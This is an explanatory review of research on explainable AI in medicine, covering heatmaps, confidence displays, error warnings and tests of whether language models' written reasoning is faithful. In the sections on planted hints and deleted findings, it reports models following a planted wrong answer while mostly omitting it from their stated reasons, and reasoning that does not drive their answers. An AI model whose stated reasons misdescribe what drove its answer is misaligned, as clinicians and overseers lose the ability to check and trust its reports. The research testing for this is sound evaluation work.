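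The white box worked best as a quality check. Practitioners' median performance at identifying individual arousals was about 30% better than with the black box. Both the white box and the later check took more time. Most participants preferred to have help from the start, which was faster. Seven of the eight participants said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

The 30% is hard to interpret because of two features of the design. The white box displayed the model's confidence and decision threshold as well as the signals behind each choice, so the confidence display may have produced much of the gain. Kraft and colleagues also report their main comparison with unaided experts against the same clinical standard they used to train the model, so practitioners can score better simply by agreeing with the model more often.

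### An explanation edited by doctors

Clinicians can benefit from an explanation only if they pay attention to its content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese study, tested whether they do. Eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, first without AI, then with a dose suggested by the AI, and finally with that dose and an explanation, with at least a week between rounds. A hospital in Shanghai had used the AI system since December 2022.

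Clinicians' doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the suggestion and 0.89 with the explanation. The drop from 1.01 to 0.89 was not statistically significant. Clinicians with one to three years of experience improved significantly over the three rounds, while more senior ones hardly changed. Average confidence rose in both groups, from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 8.49 with the explanation.

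In ten further cases, the researchers shuffled the explanation without telling the clinicians, so that a blood glucose reading might appear with the contribution of the patient's age. The benefit of the explanation shrank and in places reversed, especially for the junior clinicians. This suggests that the explanation's content influenced the clinicians. In a non-medical experiment that Nagendran and colleagues describe, by contrast, good and poor explanations influenced people's answers equally.

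However, the shuffling test is small, and its measure of benefit combines dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who became less confident after seeing a nonsensical explanation would be scored as benefiting less, even though doubt was the right response.

A more serious problem is that He and colleagues constrained the explanations until they agreed with medical knowledge. They started with a method related to SHAP that also scores pairs of inputs, and added the constraints after three specialists reviewed its output. In one example, a patient's insulin before lunch had been halved and their glucose after lunch had risen. In the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose. The doctors considered that wrong, and in the constrained version it raised the dose.

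If the model did lower the dose for that reason, the correction made the explanation more plausible but less faithful, and hid a fault that a clinician needed to know about. The explanation's top ten features included 80.6% of the features the specialists chose, up from 58.6%, but that measures only plausibility.

### Ten people and ten different responses

An explanation that has little effect on average may still help some clinicians and harm others. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The participants judged 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation consisted of heatmaps and parts of training images that the model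 had matched to the new image.

The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The second improvement was not significant, and practice could have contributed to it because everyone saw the explanations last. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying its estimate every time. They may have been especially willing to accept the model's help because sonographers normally measure a fetus rather than estimate its age by eye.

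Individual responses varied widely. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two others agreed with it on every image both before and after. Some made larger errors with the explanations than without them.

Nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, including their age, experience and opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit. Afterwards, participants who said the explanations had helped were usually those whose errors had fallen (correlation −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error). Nagendran's team found the opposite in intensive care. The findings may differ because the ultrasound study compared ratings with improvement, while the intensive-care study compared them with how closely doctors followed the advice. The ultrasound result could also be due to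 chance, since the study had only ten participants.

The explanations made participants slightly more confident in their estimates but didn't significantly change their stated trust in the model. By the end of the study, participants were less comfortable with using such software at work. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some participants lost trust because the model assessed images differently than they did.

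### Two reviews with different counts

Two systematic searches published in 2026 give very different impressions of this research. Ud Din and colleagues examined 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Explanations had a positive effect on trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and on decisions in 23 of 34. Of the other 11 studies of decisions, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

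*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covered clinical AI more broadly and included 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. The share with a clear benefit was 38%, compared with 68% in the other review.

Different comparators explain at least part of this gap. Jackson and colleagues describe their counts as comparisons with AI that gives no explanation. Ud Din and colleagues also accepted comparisons with no AI at all, so a study could count as a success for explanations even if only the AI's advice had helped.

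In a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain MRI scans, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction alone. Adding a heatmap brought no further significant improvement, but Ud Din and colleagues count the full rise, to 88.5%, among the positive effects of explanations. Of the changes the neurosurgeons made in response to the explanations, 31% were incorrect.

The same pattern appears in three of the experiments described above.

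| Experiment | No AI | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model, accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Nicolson and colleagues, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| He and colleagues, average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

The last column shows four successes when compared with the first, but only four small improvements over the column before it, none of them clearly distinguishable from chance. Jackson and colleagues therefore list the experiment by Jabbour's team as showing no effect of explanations.

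The comparator probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the reviews also differ in the size of the studies they accepted. Jackson and colleagues required at least 30 participants, and their studies had a median of 86. The other review's studies had a median of 10, and it rated about 60% of them as having a high risk of bias. Small studies produce more variable results, and journals may be less likely to publish one that finds no effect.

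The more rigorous studies in the larger collection had results closer to Jackson and colleagues'. Ud Din and colleagues rated eight studies as having a low risk of bias and describe effects on diagnosis for three of them. In the first, heatmaps didn't significantly help the neurosurgeons. In the second, a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. In the third, 45 emergency physicians used an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps on chest radiographs during routine work and didn't change their diagnoses, even though the model was highly accurate. A less rigorous study at three centres did find that diagnosis improved in practice.

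The two reviews also differ on trust. Of ten studies that Jackson and colleagues examined, four found that explanations increased trust or similar attitudes, three found a decrease and three found no effect. An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found a positive association in four of seven imaging studies. One example is a survey in which 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. To answer such a question, people have to guess how much they would have trusted the AI without the explanations.

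A fall in trust can also be a good result. In two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, trust fell when the AI explained wrong advice, as calibrated trust should.

### Which kinds of explanation helped

The type of explanation can matter as much as whether there is one. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared local explanations, which are about the case at hand, with global ones, which are about how the model works in general. According to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*, the local explanation directed the physician to an area of the radiograph, while the global one gave more general reasoning and used similar images from earlier examinations.

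The participants were 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that each read eight chest radiographs with suggestions from a simulated assistant about as accurate as an expert. Physicians performed better and were more receptive to the advice when it came with local explanations. Prinster and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation affected diagnosis and trust, even when physicians were unaware of it.

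This is good evidence that pointing to a place on the image is more persuasive than describing the model in general. It is weaker evidence that either kind of explanation is better than advice alone, although Jackson and colleagues count the study among the five that found an improvement. They also cite a study in which ear, nose and throat specialists agreed with AI more often when its explanations were local. Two other studies compared different kinds of local explanation and found no difference in performance.

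Ud Din and colleagues favour explanations based on examples, because comparing cases makes clinicians think about alternatives. In the largest experiment they cite, 118 people saw either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap. Those who saw counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts. Two smaller studies measured decisions. In one, the accuracy of 16 readers rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they were shown similar cases. In the other, ten clinicians made better diagnoses when they saw evidence both for and against a finding.

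Other results make that preference less convincing. Examples brought no significant improvement in the ultrasound study, and the intensive-care physicians in the eye-tracking study rated similar patients as the least useful of their four explanations. In the experiment by Prinster's team, the explanation that used similar images was the less effective one. Showing evidence against the finding may be more promising, since a heatmap that marks only supporting evidence gives a doctor no reason to reject a flag. A study with ten clinicians is too small to settle the matter.

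### Experience, uncertainty and wrong advice

Explanations often help less experienced clinicians more. Jackson and colleagues include a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations improved physicians' accuracy in reviewing chest radiographs, but only among those who were not specialists in the task. The junior clinicians in the insulin study showed a similar pattern. Less experienced clinicians have more errors to correct and are generally more willing to accept advice.

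Non-experts' willingness to follow advice also makes them more vulnerable when the advice is wrong. In two studies in the review, they were more likely than experts to follow wrong advice. But experience doesn't reliably protect clinicians. In one study of neurology decisions, experts who considered the explanations useful performed worse.

The pattern also changes with the difficulty of the case. When the simulated assistant in the study by Prinster's team expressed low certainty, experts benefited from the explanations and non-experts didn't. A non-expert can gain from a confident, correct suggestion by following it, but when the assistant is unsure, judging the marked evidence takes knowledge of the disease. Yet specialist knowledge wasn't enough in a 2024 experiment by Carmichael and colleagues, in which optometrists saw ambiguous outputs from an eye-scan model. According to Jackson and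 colleagues, the explanations increased the optometrists' trust and worsened their performance.

Whether the AI's advice is right matters most. Jackson and colleagues name three studies (Jacobs et al., Prinster et al. and Senoner et al.) in which explanations made clinicians more likely to do worse when the AI was wrong. Two of these are also among the five studies in the review that found an overall improvement, so an explanation can raise average performance while making clinicians more likely to accept some of the AI's errors. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which researchers designed the explanations by hand. Heatmaps didn't reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical information.

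This is a particular concern for the emergency department, where 49 of every 69 flags in the earlier example were false. Most doctors there aren't radiologists, and the heatmap is a local explanation, so it may well make them more willing to accept both correct and false flags. If acceptance of both rose by five percentage points, doctors would act on one more collapsed lung and two or three more false alarms in every 1,000 radiographs. The heatmap would then be worth showing only if it prevented more harm in the one patient than it caused in the others.

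## Testing written explanations from language models

Most of the explanations in those experiments were pictures or numbers. Suppose the emergency department replaces its pneumothorax software with a language model that can read radiographs. The doctor now sees this text beside the flag: "A thin line runs parallel to the right chest wall, with no lung markings beyond it. Oxygen saturation is 91%. These findings indicate a pneumothorax." This gives the doctor more to check than a red patch does, because each sentence is a claim about the patient.

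A language model writes equally fluent prose whether or not its claims are true. The diagnosis and the reasons given for it can also be wrong independently of each other. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) includes a sample display with the diagnosis "atelectasis" above a written report that never mentions atelectasis. One sentence of the report rules out acute disease of the heart and lungs, and another describes a small pneumothorax.

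Even if every sentence in a language model's explanation is true, the model may have reached its answer in some other way. The same is true of chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out with their answers. An auditor therefore has to test whether the stated reasons affect the answer, and separately check whether they are true.

### Changing a clinical fact

One test is to change a fact in the case, run the model again and check whether its reasoning reflects the change. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, did this with multiple-choice medical questions. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and the model Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model's reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness and its answer stayed the same.

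Other edits changed the patient's age or sex, or turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever". The table shows the results for 11 models with publicly available weights. Xu and colleagues report two of the four figures, and the other two follow by subtraction.

| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 16.6% | 72.9% |

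Keeping the original answer after an edit was usually acceptable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. In 72.9% of results, the answer stayed the same but the reasoning showed no sign of the new fact, and that omission is worrying. The 16.6% of results in which the edit changed the answer and the stated reasons didn't mention it are arguably worse for a doctor. Meditron-7B had by far the lowest share of unchanged answers with no mention of the new fact (25.6%), but only because another 52.5% of its results were changed answers with no mention of it.

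A faithful explanation doesn't have to mention every fact, especially one that makes no difference to the answer. Xu and colleagues accept this objection and offer two further tests that avoid it. In the first, they shortened the model's reasoning or altered a step, then had the model continue from the changed version. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points for 11 of 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the second, nine models answered without any reasoning, and the median difference in accuracy was 0.4 points. But the models in the first test still had the question and could solve it again, so that test shows only that they didn't need the written steps, and they may still have used them in their original answers.

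Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. This is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful, which would mean that the text misdescribes what did drive the answer. The 11 models in the table are small and well behind today's best. The researchers kept only the answers from the three commercial models, so the study can't show whether those models' reasoning followed the edits.

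### Deleting the cited finding

If a model gives a finding as a reason for its diagnosis, the auditor can delete that finding from the case and see whether the diagnosis changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasons and quoted the passage of the question behind each one. The researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Their main measure is

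causal density = (1/N) × Σᵢ (number of deletions that changed the answer to question i / number of reasons given for question i),

where N is the number of questions. It was about 0.10 for all three models, so deleting a cited passage changed the answer only about one time in ten.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions helped more often than they harmed, which they take as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. For ChatGPT-5, deletions corrected wrong answers at a rate 28 points higher than the rate at which they made right ones wrong. But ChatGPT-5 had answered only eight questions wrongly, so the correction rate is based on those eight. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points after the deletions, depending on the model, so deletions spoiled more answers than they corrected.

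The causal density of 0.10 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. As in occlusion tests of heatmaps, removing one clue may not change the answer if another remains. An auditor should also delete findings in pairs, and compare the results with those from deleting uncited passages of similar length. If deleting cited passages changes the answer no more often than deleting uncited ones, the citations provide little evidence of what the model used.

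Even a model that is accurate and gives the same reasons every time needs these tests, because it can repeat a reason on every run without that reason ever affecting its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which also deletes text and records changes in the answer, warns that accuracy, consistency and consensus are misleading indicators of faithfulness. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends extending the deletion test from multiple-choice questions to free-text diagnoses, which are closer to what a hospital would use.

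### Planting a hint

Afolabi and colleagues also added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when option B was wrong. ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations but still often followed it, while the other two models almost never mentioned it. A subtler cue, making B the correct answer to every example question, had hardly any effect, and the models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

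In a hospital, the hint might be a referral note that already names a diagnosis. If the model adopts the referring doctor's guess but gives other reasons for it, the emergency doctor may think that two independent opinions agree. *Position, Not Provenance* (Basu, 2026) describes a refinement of this test for models that read images, in which the planted finding stays the same but the prompt attributes it to a senior radiologist, a medical student or the model's own earlier work. If the answer changes when only the attribution changes, the model is responding to the source and not just to the evidence.

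Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. In their tests on general reasoning tasks, many explanations that failed the hint test passed other faithfulness tests. When the models had more room to write, the share of explanations that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. Lack of room can't fully explain the medical results, because Claude mentioned hints most often despite a limit of 300 tokens (words or parts of words). A doctor also needs to know that the diagnosis came from the referral note, whether leaving that out makes the explanation unfaithful or only incomplete.

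### Checking each claim

Faithfulness tests don't show whether the stated reasons are true. To find out, the auditor divides the text into single claims and checks each against its source. For the emergency patient, a radiologist would look for the line and the missing lung markings on the film, and someone else would look up the oxygen reading in the record. If the text cites a guideline, the auditor has to open it and confirm that the passage exists and supports the claim. The auditor should also note important omissions, such as a chest drain that is already in place.

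Testing written explanations takes clinicians a long time, so some researchers use a second language model as a judge. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, calibrated one against physicians' ratings on 110 cases, then used it to score 3,040 reports on 190 other cases. They scored factual grounding, coherence of reasoning and the final conclusion separately. This is useful because a well-argued report can rest on a finding that the patient doesn't have. A hospital that used such a judge would still need its own clinicians to check a sample of the scores, and the scores would not measure faithfulness.

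False claims don't necessarily make clinicians suspicious. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, an early study, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) had three experienced doctors evaluate explanations a language model had written for diagnoses. The explanations significantly increased the doctors' agreement with the diagnoses, although between 5% and 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors.

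### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The largest gain for written reasoning comes from a randomised trial by researchers at LMU Munich and other institutions. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group had no AI, and the other three saw different outputs from GPT-4:

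- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification
- one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

The reasoning group's accuracy was 12.2 points higher than that of the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points higher than the single-diagnosis group's (0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points higher than the list group's (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes.

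The results don't support that conclusion well, because the three groups received advice of different quality. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. One more correct case out of 20 can raise a group's accuracy by up to five points, which is most of the 7.2-point difference. An analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct still favoured the reasoning. But Spitzer and colleagues also analysed only the cases in which the advice was equally right or wrong in all three formats. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. This second analysis left out the cases where AI advice made the most difference, so it could have missed a real benefit.

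Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were no better at rejecting wrong advice than those who saw a single diagnosis. They followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% in the single-diagnosis group, but the 30.4% figure comes from only four cases, each judged by 23 radiologists. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also did not seem to check the diagnosis against it. They accepted 90.8% of correct diagnoses when the explanation was correct and 94.0% when it was incorrect.

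Radiologists deferred much more to the lists. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it as their own answer 63.3% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80.0% of the time if the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list seem complete, so radiologists stop looking for others. But the model made different mistakes in each format, so the wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may simply have been more believable.

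### Text against heatmaps on chest radiographs

*Fool Me Once?* comes closer to the emergency department's situation. Its participants were doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest radiographs but weren't specialist radiologists. For each image, the software named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. The advice was right in 70% of cases. A text generator trained on sentences from radiology reports produced the written explanations, and Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, so the researchers could distinguish errors in the advice from errors in the explanation.

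Across all cases, participants were about equally accurate with text, a heatmap, both or neither. But when the advice was wrong, they were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The text was most misleading when its content was mostly correct but the diagnosis was wrong. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to accept the wrong advice than with no explanation.

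An accurate description of the lungs can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. For the emergency patient, the text might correctly describe a thin line on the right side of the chest but attribute it to a pneumothorax when it is a skin fold.

The combination of text and heatmap did best when right advice came with good explanations and wrong advice with poor ones. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than without an explanation. A hospital can't count on this benefit, because experts must judge both the advice and the explanation before anyone knows whether their quality matches.

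The problem wasn't apparent from participants' preferences. On average, they ranked text first and heatmaps last, and they thought the model was 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although the same classifier supplied all the advice. They spent 42.8 seconds per image with text, compared with 36.0 without an explanation.

### Preferred formats and wrong diagnoses

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversational AI, compared explanations presented as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table and highlighted text. Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients with lung disease, choosing from three options. The system made more mistakes in half of the sessions than in the other half.

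The format had no significant effect on accuracy, which ranged from 95.5% to 97.3%. It did affect trust, which averaged 4.17 out of 5 for highlighted text and 3.02 for tables. Reliability affected trust more than format did. When the system made more mistakes, trust fell from 4.66 to 2.72, while accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.5%. With accuracy so close to 100%, the study had little chance of detecting whether one format improved it. The study also had no group without explanations.

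Decision times suggest that some formats lead doctors to check more. With the decision tree, doctors took 79 seconds per case when the system was reliable and 107 when it wasn't. With highlighted text, the increase was only from 87 to 96 seconds. Perhaps the tree gave doctors more steps to check once they became suspicious, but the extra time didn't produce a measurable gain in accuracy.

Wagner and Schlippe's survey included 33 participants, about 15% of them medical students. For each of several kinds of explanation, participants saw one correct and one false AI diagnosis, and overall 50% trusted the false ones. They most liked the display that combined a written report with a box drawn around the suspected disease, but even with it, 32% of their diagnoses were wrong and another 20% partly wrong. Each display came with only one false diagnosis, so the survey can't separate the effect of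 the display from the difficulty of the case.

### Why text helped in one trial and misled in another

The Munich trial and *Fool Me Once?* seem to contradict each other, but they differ in several ways that could explain the results.

| | Spitzer and colleagues | *Fool Me Once?* |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience | Doctors and students, not specialist radiologists |
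| Task | Write a diagnosis | Judge whether a named finding is present |
| Correct advice | 80% with reasoning, 75% with a single diagnosis | 70% in every condition |
| Main comparison | No AI, or AI advice in another format | The same AI with another explanation or none |
| Effect of text when advice was wrong | Followed about as often as a single diagnosis | Less accurate than with a heatmap or both |

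Much of the contradiction comes from the different comparison groups. The 12.2-point gain is relative to radiologists without AI, so it includes the benefit of GPT-4's diagnoses. *Fool Me Once?* had no group without AI. Neither experiment found a clear overall benefit from written reasons over similar advice with little or no explanation. Even in the Munich trial, that comparison isn't strictly between text and no text, because the single-diagnosis output averaged 63 words and sometimes contained a brief rationale.

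The error rate explains less. Suppose written explanations raise doctors' acceptance of both right and wrong advice by five percentage points, and that doctors decide correctly whenever they accept right advice or reject wrong advice. If 80% of the advice is right, 100 cases produce four more correct decisions and one more error, a net gain of three. If 70% is right, the net gain is two. The lower accuracy in *Fool Me Once?* would therefore shrink the benefit, but at 70% it couldn't turn the benefit into harm unless the explanations raised acceptance of wrong advice by nearly 12 points for every five points on right advice.

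The task and the readers probably account for some of the remaining difference. A radiologist who has to write a diagnosis may benefit from a suggestion they hadn't considered, and has the knowledge to reject a poor one. A less experienced doctor asked only whether pneumonia is present already has a diagnosis to consider, so the text mainly adds reasons to agree. This account is plausible but untested, because the two experiments also used different models and kinds of text. Testing it would require giving specialists and non-specialists the same advice, with and without the same text, in both tasks.

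Neither experiment tested whether the text was faithful to the model, but unfaithful text can still help a clinician check a claim. Even if the sentence about missing lung markings had no effect on the model's score, the emergency doctor could look beyond the line, see blood vessels continuing to the chest wall, and conclude that the line is probably a skin fold. Xu and colleagues note that reasoning that doesn't drive the answer may still help a reader audit it.

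A doctor can confirm that a claim about the patient is true, and the diagnosis can still be wrong. In the dermatology study, physicians often gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support the assistant's wrong one. The most useful claims for catching an error are those that would be false if the diagnosis were wrong. For a collapsed lung, "no lung markings beyond the line" is such a claim, whereas "the patient is breathless" would be true of many emergency patients whose lungs haven't collapsed.

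## Choosing what to display and monitoring its use in a hospital

The emergency department has to decide what to display beside the pneumothorax flag. A heatmap or a paragraph of reasons competes for the doctor's attention with simpler displays, such as the model's confidence, its record on similar cases or a warning about its known errors. The software could also hold back the flag until the doctor has entered their own reading.

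### Confidence and track records

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared some of these displays. Its participants were 272 US adults, not clinicians, recruited through the online study platform Prolific. They used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year, and learned after each answer whether it was correct. One group worked alone, and the other four saw suggestions from a model that was right 80% of the time.

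| Display | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% |
| Suggestion and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Suggestion and the model's confidence | 82.5% |
| Suggestion and the model's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups scored significantly better than people with no AI. The study doesn't report whether they also scored significantly better than people who saw the suggestion alone. Judging by the spread of the scores, the 3.5-point advantage from showing confidence is borderline significant, and the 2.5-point advantage from showing the track record could easily be due to chance.

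Showing people the model's overall accuracy made them follow it more often but hardly changed their scores. The figure is the same for every case, so it can't show which suggestions to reject. It can also mislead, as in the earlier example, where the pneumothorax software is right about 95% of radiographs but 71% of its flags are false.

Confidence and the track record differ from case to case, so they can help people decide when to follow the model, but they can also be wrong. The model was wrong in eight of the 40 scored cases. The researchers had selected those eight so that both figures were suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. When the figures were low, the odds of following the wrong suggestion were 39% lower for people who saw the confidence, and 45% lower for people who saw the track record, than for people who saw no figure. When the figures were high, the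 odds were 2.8 times as high with confidence and 1.9 times as high with the track record. Overall, neither display significantly changed how often people followed wrong suggestions, but both roughly doubled the odds of following a right one, which probably explains most of the gain.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) uses this experiment to recommend showing physicians a track record. It correctly reports that overall accuracy didn't improve decisions, but its case for preferring the track record to confidence is weak. Confidence did at least as well on average. The paper describes the track record as especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong, although in those cases it made people more likely to follow the error than showing no figure did. The track record did less harm than confidence, but the difference wasn't significant.

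A hospital would also need many past cases to calculate a useful track record. Behzad and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first one's errors, used it to sort people into groups, and displayed the share of each group that the first model had classified correctly. The emergency department could group flags by features such as whether the patient was lying flat. At 69 flags per 1,000 radiographs, a department that takes 2,000 radiographs a month would have 138 flags a month, or about 14 in each of ten groups. If four of the 14 flags in a group were correct, the true share of correct flags in that group could plausibly be from 12% to 55%.

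Other experiments give less reason to expect confidence displays to help much. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants solved visual puzzles with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, they recovered from its error in 37.5% of cases if they saw its predicted probability and in 16.2% if they saw an explanation from a language model. But people who saw the probability also agreed with correct predictions less often (75.8% against 84.2%). No display significantly improved accuracy over the prediction alone. Participants without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so people often could not check the AI's answer themselves.

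*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) tested ways of presenting an AI's uncertainty and recorded each participant's initial decision. After participants saw the AI's advice, their accuracy rose on every case the AI got right and fell on every case it got wrong. More than half had initially been right about two of the three cases the AI got wrong.

The model's confidence score is still the best starting point for the emergency department. It is available for every radiograph and detects wrong flags better than a heatmap's position does. Once the department has enough labelled cases, it should convert the score into a local frequency, such as "about 35 of every 100 flags with this score were correct".

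### Warnings about errors

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings make people less likely to copy an AI's mistakes. Participants classified images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common, first 60 images with an AI's help and then 25 alone. The tissue and the disease were fictitious. The AI consistently made one type of error, either false positives or false negatives.

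In the first experiment, one group of university students learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third received no figure. The two figures are equivalent, but the error figure did more to reduce the number of wrong suggestions students followed. It also made them less likely to repeat the AI's errors when they later worked alone. In a second experiment, a general warning about possible errors and biases also reduced this repetition of the AI's errors.

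In the third experiment, participants who used the AI made more errors than those who had no AI help, even though the warning gave some protection. The conditions were favourable to a warning, since anyone could see which colour was more common. An emergency doctor who is unsure about a faint line can't check the AI's flag so easily, even after a warning. The benefit of the wording is also uncertain, because an earlier experiment by Kim and Song, cited by Vicente and Matute, found no difference between describing an AI as 80% accurate and describing it as having a 20% error rate.

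A more specific warning describes the cases the AI gets wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested such warnings on several tasks. In one, people had to tell two types of woodpecker apart. Those who saw only the AI's predictions did worse than people with no AI, but those who had been told about the AI's failures did as well as the group without it. On satellite images, the warnings did not change overall accuracy. In another task, they improved accuracy mainly because people followed the AI more often on cases without a warning.

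The pneumothorax software could display a warning that it often mistakes skin folds for a lung edge. Doctors would then know what to check, which they can't learn from a general error rate. But they might also trust every flag that appears without a warning, so the department should add specific warnings only after testing the software locally for other common causes of error.

### Asking for the doctor's reading first

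In the veterinary study described earlier, radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, if they recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's. *Nothing works without the doctor* reports that a large proportion of the physicians interviewed preferred to work in this order, completing their own assessment and then using the system's recommendation to question that assessment.

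Doctors who decide before seeing the AI's advice may hold on to a wrong first reading. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied the diagnosis of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. Of the decisions they changed, 9% went from right to wrong even though the AI was right, and experienced examiners made such changes more often. The study doesn't show that deciding first caused these results.

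Unlike the other displays, asking for a first reading also gives the hospital the information it needs to measure how much clinicians rely on the software during routine work.

### What clinicians say they want

Three interview studies published in 2026 asked clinicians about explanations. None of them measured whether the explanations improved decisions.

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about software that predicts up to eight hours in advance that a patient will deteriorate. Participants wanted explanations most for complex or unfamiliar cases, and thought junior staff would need them more than senior staff. They expected explanations to matter less as they gained experience with a reliable system. Ten of the 14 wanted information they could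 act on, such as a trend in the patient's breathing rate. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased.

For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German professionals three explanations of the same prediction about a patient whose heart failure might be about to worsen. Most preferred SHAP because its chart was intuitive. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting what to do, although Haas and colleagues caution against basing treatment on them without careful limits. They found Anchors, which state a short rule sufficient for the prediction, too superficial. Haas and colleagues suggest a layered display, with a quick overview and optional detail.

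Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The participants tried a prototype that used LIME to explain the risk that treatment would stop controlling the virus. They considered patients' social circumstances central when assessing risk themselves. They also said their trust would depend on the system's performance and develop over time. The prototype was a static mock-up, and its risk levels weren't real predictions for the patients shown, so participants couldn't find out whether following it would have helped.

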